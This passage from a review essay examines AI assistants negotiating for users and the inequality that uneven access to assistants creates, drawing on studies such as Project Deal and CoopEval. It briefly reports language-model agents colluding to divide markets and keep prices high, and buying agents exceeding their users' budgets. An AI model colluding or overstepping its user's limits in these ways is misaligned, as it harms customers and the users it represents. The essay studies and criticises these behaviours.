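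The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that transparency might also make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive. If Robert's assistant can verify that Rita's will never accept pizza, it has to give way.

Trusted third parties look more practical for now. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with instructions to maximise their own points. On a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 7% without help. The score rose to 70% when they could hand their decision to a mediator whose rules were public, and to 80% when they could sign contracts that attached payments to actions. Information about other players' past behaviour helped much less, raising scores to between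 23% and 32%. These are small games, and the researchers' software enforced every contract, whereas real assistants would need courts, payment systems or platforms to do that.

### Project Deal

The theory assumes skilled negotiators with powerful ways to commit. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how ordinary assistants traded ordinary goods. In December 2025 the company set up a marketplace for 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Its model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then Claude agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already owned, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

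Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, including the one whose deals were carried out, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Anthropic compared sales of the same items across all four markets and estimated that Opus earned $2.68 more per item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference is more than a fifth of the $12 median price. In one case, a broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

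People hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Some participants had told their agents to bargain hard, which had no significant effect on whether items sold or what buyers paid. Sellers who did this got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from higher asking prices. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) suggests one reason such instructions may achieve little. The agents it tested could identify the other side's preferences, but did not reliably use that information to trade one concession for another.

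Project Deal is only an indirect test of the claim about fast and hard commitment. The software called on agents in random order, so speed gave no advantage, and a low opening offer did not bind the agent that made it. The experiment shows that better negotiators win more, which is different from gaining an advantage through commitment. On trust, the results support Hughes and his co-authors in one respect, since people did not see what their assistants had cost them. But someone who thinks a deal was fair has no reason to distrust the other party. At these stakes, the losses were more likely to go unnoticed than to damage a relationship.

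The 69 participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the models. They traded in a friendly market, and 52 of them finished the survey. The real market used only Opus, so nobody lost money through Haiku. Anthropic acknowledges that the price estimates may also be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities as well as at haggling. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest one.

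Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had found a similar pattern in simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property. They paired nine models as buyers and sellers. The buyer knew the retail price and its own budget, while the seller also knew an estimated wholesale cost. Weaker models facing the strong model DeepSeek-R1 paid 1% to 2% more as buyers, and got 7% to 14% less as sellers, than DeepSeek-R1 did when it played both sides. The buyers' losses are much smaller than in Project Deal, perhaps because buyers have less room for error when they know the retail price than when they bargain over a second-hand bike. But the average purchase cost about $1.4 million, so 2% comes to nearly $30,000.

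Zhu and colleagues also found failures that have little to do with the other side's skill. Qwen2.5-7B, the model worst at following budgets, exceeded its user's limit in about 12% of cases. Some buying assistants revealed a generous budget and then paid more than the retail price, and assistants with larger budgets generally bargained less. The study used real products but no real users, relied on GPT-4o's estimates of wholesale costs, and tested models that are now old. Still, both studies found that a weaker assistant gets its user a worse deal, so it matters who can afford a stronger one.

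Walmart has already used negotiating agents from the company Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). In the study's 9,840 negotiations between language models, more capable models created more value and were more reliable. Better assistants can therefore increase the total gains as well as win a larger share of them.

### Agreements that harm outsiders

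Two assistants can also reach a bargain that harms someone else. Gabriel and colleagues do not list collusion among the risks in chapter 14, although Hughes and Dafoe had warned about price-fixing in their 2020 paper. Hammond and colleagues devote a section to it. Tennenholtz's program can produce collusion in the same way it produces cooperation. If "cooperate" means keeping prices high and "defect" means undercutting the other seller, two sellers that both run the program earn 3 each instead of 2, while their customers pay higher prices.

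Simpler software may already have done something similar. Hammond and colleagues describe the German petrol market, where stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Profit margins rose by 9% in places with more than one station and by 28% in those with exactly two, which suggests that the algorithms had learned not to compete. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that language models acting as firms have divided up markets without communicating. It also describes research by Affonso (2026) in which platforms and sellers learned, without any agreement between them, to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. Their strategies reinforced each other and harmed consumers.

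Collusion of this kind may be easier to produce in a laboratory than in a real market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most experiments use identical or nearly identical agents. In its model, collusion is harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other, because the impatient one has more to gain from cutting its price now. Hughes and his co-authors expect a varied market, which would offer customers some protection, but much less if competing sellers all used the same company's AI model.

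The chapter's requirement that assistants benefit society as well as their users answers this objection, because customers are part of society. When sellers fix a price, some customers pay more and others stop buying, so customers usually lose more than the sellers gain. The sellers' assistants therefore fail to meet the requirement, however well they cooperated. Rita and Robert's coin flip would meet it, since it harms nobody else.

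This answers the objection in principle, but the verifiable commitments and wider range of binding agreements hoped for in the chapter would help a cartel just as well. Competition law is meant to prevent collusion, but Hammond and colleagues warn that it may not cover software that nobody intended to collude. Readable programs could help because, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out, regulators could audit them. If sellers had to disclose the code that sets their prices, an authority could look for a rule that rewards a rival for keeping prices high.

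## Unequal access to assistants

A weaker assistant gets its user a worse deal, often without the user noticing, as Project Deal found. Other people will have no assistant, or will have to deal with one that harms them. In chapter 15, Bergman, Shelby and Gabriel call all these situations "differential access".

A paywall may shut people out of an assistant completely, or a provider may admit only members of certain institutions. In the chapter's example, an assistant helps applicants write better college essays. Places are limited, so an applicant without the assistant may lose a place to someone who has it. Exclusion does not always harm people. If an assistant helps a few researchers find a new drug, patients who have never used the assistant may benefit, provided the drug reaches them. Bergman and her co-authors note that Covid-19 vaccines did not reach everyone equally.

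Other people have an assistant that works less well for them. It may be slow on a poor internet connection, lack features that paying customers get, or misunderstand a regional accent. These users can still get most things done, but they spend more time on them and miss some opportunities.

The chapter's example of a harmful assistant helps police identify suspects but is worse at telling Black people apart, so officers arrest the wrong person. The officers are the users, and they may face lawsuits and public anger, but the person they arrest suffers more. This example stretches the word "access", because that person never wanted to use the assistant. A footnote describes a case that fits the word better, in which welfare claimants must deal with an automated system instead of a caseworker and lose benefits because of its errors.

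Some of these failures are hard to detect. A job applicant who gets no offer cannot tell whether a better candidate won or the assistant spoiled the application. Errors may be random, or they may systematically affect one group, such as speakers of a particular language. Systematic errors add to existing disadvantages, and correcting them takes work aimed at the affected group. Bergman and her co-authors also distinguish direct barriers, which keep people from using an assistant, from indirect ones, which keep them from something else, such as a job or a benefit. A cheaper phone removes a direct barrier, but it does not help someone whose assistant keeps filling in the benefits form incorrectly.

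For the same reason, access takes more than owning a device. The chapter draws on the sociologist Jan van Dijk, who held that people also need to want and trust a technology, know how to operate it, and have worthwhile ways to use it. One Laptop per Child, a programme that supplied cheap laptops to children in poorer countries, largely failed because its designers misjudged conditions in the places that received them.

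### Voice assistants and compulsory technology

One of the chapter's two case studies concerns voice assistants and African American Vernacular English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Mengesha and colleagues found in 2021 that speakers changed how they talked to make the software work, and that some felt alienated when they realised it was failing them because of who they were. Current assistants may understand dialects better than those systems did, but the study also points to a lasting problem for developers. When users switch to another way of speaking, the software works, so its records no longer show that it fails for their dialect.

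The other case study is about technology that people cannot refuse. India's Aadhaar identity system uses scans of faces, irises and fingerprints, and people need it to claim government benefits. In 2023, migrants at the US border who did not use a government app called CBP One had to meet a higher standard to claim asylum. People who refuse such a system can lose money or legal protection, and those who are willing to use it may lose the same things if it works badly for them.

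Bergman and her co-authors expect that people may one day need an assistant to book a hospital appointment or get a phone connection. Suppose, for example, that 30 patients want 20 appointments and each has a two in three chance of getting one. If half of them then get assistants that book instantly, all 15 users get an appointment. The other 15 patients compete for the remaining five, so their chance falls to one in three. The hospital treats no more people than before. If it then accepts bookings only from assistants, the patients without one get no appointments and five go unused.

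The chapter gives organisations that adopt assistants a duty to understand how the technology's limitations affect the people they serve. It does not require them to keep a phone line or staffed desk open, although doing so would most directly protect patients who have no assistant or a bad one.

### Favouring fellow users

Non-users could also lose out socially. In chapter 14, Hughes and his co-authors imagine that users find it easier to schedule meetings with other users. A user might arrange lunch with one friend in seconds because their assistants compare calendars, but need six messages to arrange it with a friend who has no assistant. The user may then see fellow users more often without meaning to exclude anyone. People also tend to favour those who resemble them, and divisions of this kind can damage trust and fairness between groups. The telephone gave its owners a similar advantage,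 but assistants could also help their users order groceries, apply for jobs and negotiate rent.

This argument is still a conjecture, because the research behind it concerns group bias in general, not users of assistants. How much non-users are excluded would also depend largely on how assistants are designed. An assistant that can phone people or write them ordinary messages could make lunch with a non-user as easy to arrange as lunch with another user. But if assistants deal only with one another, exclusion may become self-reinforcing, because each person who gets an assistant to keep up leaves the remaining non-users more isolated.

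### Reasons for optimism

Hughes and his co-authors do not think greater inequality is inevitable. They argue that societies can still shape the technology while it is new, that less skilled workers may gain the most from it, and that software costs little to distribute.

The argument from timing was stronger in 2024. There is still time to set public rules, but companies and courts are already setting private ones. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, describe websites that block AI agents, developers that evade the blocks, and Amazon's lawsuit to keep the AI company Perplexity's shopping agents off its site. Lawmakers have been slower; US Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill on related questions only in June 2026.

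The evidence on skill is mixed. According to *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Gabriel, some studies inside firms found that AI raised the productivity of less experienced staff. But the staff in those studies used AI as a tool, and the effect may not last once agents run whole processes. Other research on industries exposed to AI found that companies hired fewer junior workers while senior employment held steady or grew.

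The results of a trial in Sierra Leone run counter to those of the firm studies. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. For eight weeks, half the classes were to spend half their lessons working in pairs with Gemini, on activities their teachers designed. On tests set by an outside organisation, these classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The margin of error was wide, from 0.03 to 0.49.

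Stronger students gained more, with the benefit rising by about 0.2 for each standard deviation a student started above the average. On that estimate, a student who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, while one who started one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. Ghahramani (2026) acknowledged this gap when announcing the results for Google DeepMind in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*.

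Price cannot explain the difference, because students in the Gemini classes used the same software in the same lessons. Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation, digital literacy and reading will be the main barriers for weaker students, which is close to van Dijk's account of access. The trial may also be compatible with the studies of workers, because a tool that supplies a good draft helps novices most, while a tutor that mostly asks questions, as Gemini did, may require skills that weaker students lack. The trial could still have narrowed the gap between these schools and richer ones while widening the gap within each class.

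The claim that software spreads cheaply has held up best. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that in July 2026 Meta made Muse Spark 1.1, a model trained to act as an agent, free in its consumer app. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found that same month that near-top performance had become two to three times cheaper in eight days. In *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Willison (2026) noted that a model with 27 billion parameters came within one point of two others with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Sol matched the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

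The situation is different for the best models. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and *Meta*, and the last column shows the cost of one test task multiplied by 365.

| Model (November 2026) | Index score | Cost per task | One task a day for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $26.54 | about $9,700 |
| Muse Wonder | 44 | $6.95 | about $2,500 |
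| Muse Ember | 36 | $0.14 | about $51 |

These are demanding tasks that take Fable 5.2 an average of 44 minutes, and many everyday errands would cost far less. But Fable 5.2, the best model, costs about 190 times as much per task as the cheapest of the three. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), down from $50 for the previous version. The cost per task still rose from the $10.85 reported in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, because the new model produced two and a half times as much text on the tests.

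Hughes and his co-authors hoped that billionaires and people on median wages would use the same assistants, as they use the same search engines. They reasoned that information is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others. A model's weights are non-rival because a company can copy them at almost no cost, but every task occupies chips that nobody else can use at that moment. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would remove Claude Fable 5 from its subscription plans and charge for it separately until the company had enough capacity.

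There is little data on who uses assistants. Sharp and colleagues cite a finding by Chatterji and colleagues (2025) that ChatGPT use grew rapidly in low- and middle-income countries, and they attribute this growth to its plain-language interface. That supports the view in chapter 14 that people need little specialist knowledge to use assistants. But chatting with a model is different from having an agent act for you, and fast growth can start from a low level. Sharp and colleagues say researchers still need to measure how the use of agents varies by income and region.

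### Agentic inequality

Sharp and colleagues define agentic inequality as differences in power and outcomes that come from unequal availability, quality and number of AI agents. Availability covers whether an agent exists for someone to use and whether that person can afford and operate it. A working agent needs software that connects it to other services, so access to a model is not enough. Quality includes reasoning, speed, reliability, the range of tools an agent can use, and its disposition. For example, an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service.

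Chapter 15 contains little about the number of agents each user has. Suppose one agent has a 20% chance of finding its user a cheap flat. If ten agents search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. If all ten search the same sites in the same way, they succeed or fail together and the chance stays at 20%. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which extra agents also helped much less when they were alike. Someone who can afford many varied agents therefore has an advantage over someone with one, even if all the agents are equally good.

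The framework accounts less well for harmful assistants. A benefits claimant whose assistant makes damaging mistakes would not be better off with more assistants like it. Sharp and colleagues come closest to addressing this problem when they discuss dependence. People with few alternatives may rely most heavily on agents, so errors and interruptions would hurt them most.

They give two reasons why agents differ from earlier technology. First, a person with many agents is more like the manager of a workforce than the owner of a better tool. Second, agents compete directly. If eleven equally fast agents try to rent the same flat and ten of them work for one person, that person has a ten in eleven chance of getting it. A better calculator, by contrast, helps its owner without making anyone else's calculations worse. The difference is partly one of degree, since ticket-buying software and automated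 traders competed directly long before language models could, but agents could bring such competition to many more parts of ordinary life.

Falling prices also help less when assistants compete directly. A cheap assistant that fills in a tax form correctly is good enough, however capable other people's assistants are. But in a negotiation, its user may still lose ground if richer people's assistants improve faster.

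### Users against platforms

Pattison and colleagues are more hopeful because they compare users with online platforms rather than with other users. Platforms benefit when customers lack the time to compare prices, dispute a charge or move their data elsewhere. An assistant could do these tasks for them, and could help customers with the same grievance complain or leave together. It could also give ordinary people the kind of help that wealthy people get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants.

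Both views can be right. Suppose a platform overcharges every customer by $10. A cheap assistant recovers $6 for its user and an expensive one recovers $9. Both users are better off, but one recovers $3 more than the other, and a non-user still loses the full $10. When two users' assistants compete for the same flat, however, one user can get it only if the other doesn't. The overall effect on inequality depends on how much of each kind of work assistants do, which nobody has measured.

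The benefits also depend on whether platforms allow assistants to use them. Pattison and colleagues argue that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an authorised assistant. Under their proposal, platforms would disclose how they treat agents, and agents would identify themselves. A platform could restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and would have to use the least restrictive measure that works. Some restrictions would be legitimate, since platforms told the researchers that an agent answering one request may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person.

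Pattison and colleagues concede that better agents may exploit weaker ones. They mention baseline services for everyone, and credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar ability, but they do not expect an easy solution. Their proposed right also protects only people who want to send an assistant, so a patient who would rather phone the hospital needs a separate right to manage without one.

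### Liberatory access

In Chapter 15, Bergman and her co-authors propose "liberatory access" as a remedy. This idea, from the disability justice writer Mia Mingus, makes access a shared responsibility instead of leaving each excluded person to find a way in. To put it into practice, they recommend Afsaneh Rigot's design method, which begins with the people whom technology serves worst. Developers usually design for the largest group of customers and adapt the product for others later, when many decisions are hard to change.

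Rigot's method has four steps:

1. Developers identify the communities that face the most risk and have the least protection, with help from people those communities trust.
2. They study the social, legal and political problems in that particular setting.
3. They put the community's needs at the centre from the first idea through development.
4. They combine what they have learned with the needs of more typical users and apply it to the whole product.

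The developers of a dating app, for example, might start with gay users in countries that criminalise homosexuality. Strong privacy protections for these users would also benefit everyone else. A hospital could start with patients whose speech its assistant misunderstands and patients who do not use an assistant. It would probably discover early that it needs to keep its phone line.

The chapter does not say who should pay for long-term work with many communities. This work is expensive, and a developer that does it alone may have to charge more than its competitors. Communities' needs can also conflict, and the method has no rule for choosing between them. Chapter 14 suggests that governments could legislate for accessibility, but neither chapter sets a minimum standard, names an inspector or proposes a penalty.

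Sharp and colleagues discuss a more definite goal, "universal basic agency", under which everyone would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful. They leave open whether the state should provide these agents or subsidise private services, and warn that a single public provider could weaken competition. The cost depends heavily on what counts as good enough. At November 2026 prices, one demanding task a day for each of 10 million people would cost about $500 million a year with Muse Ember and $97 billion with Claude Fable 5.2.

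Enforcement would also require measurement. Sharp and colleagues suggest comparing free and premium agents on the same tasks. A regulator could also compare error rates across dialects and languages, but it would have to decide how large a difference to allow.
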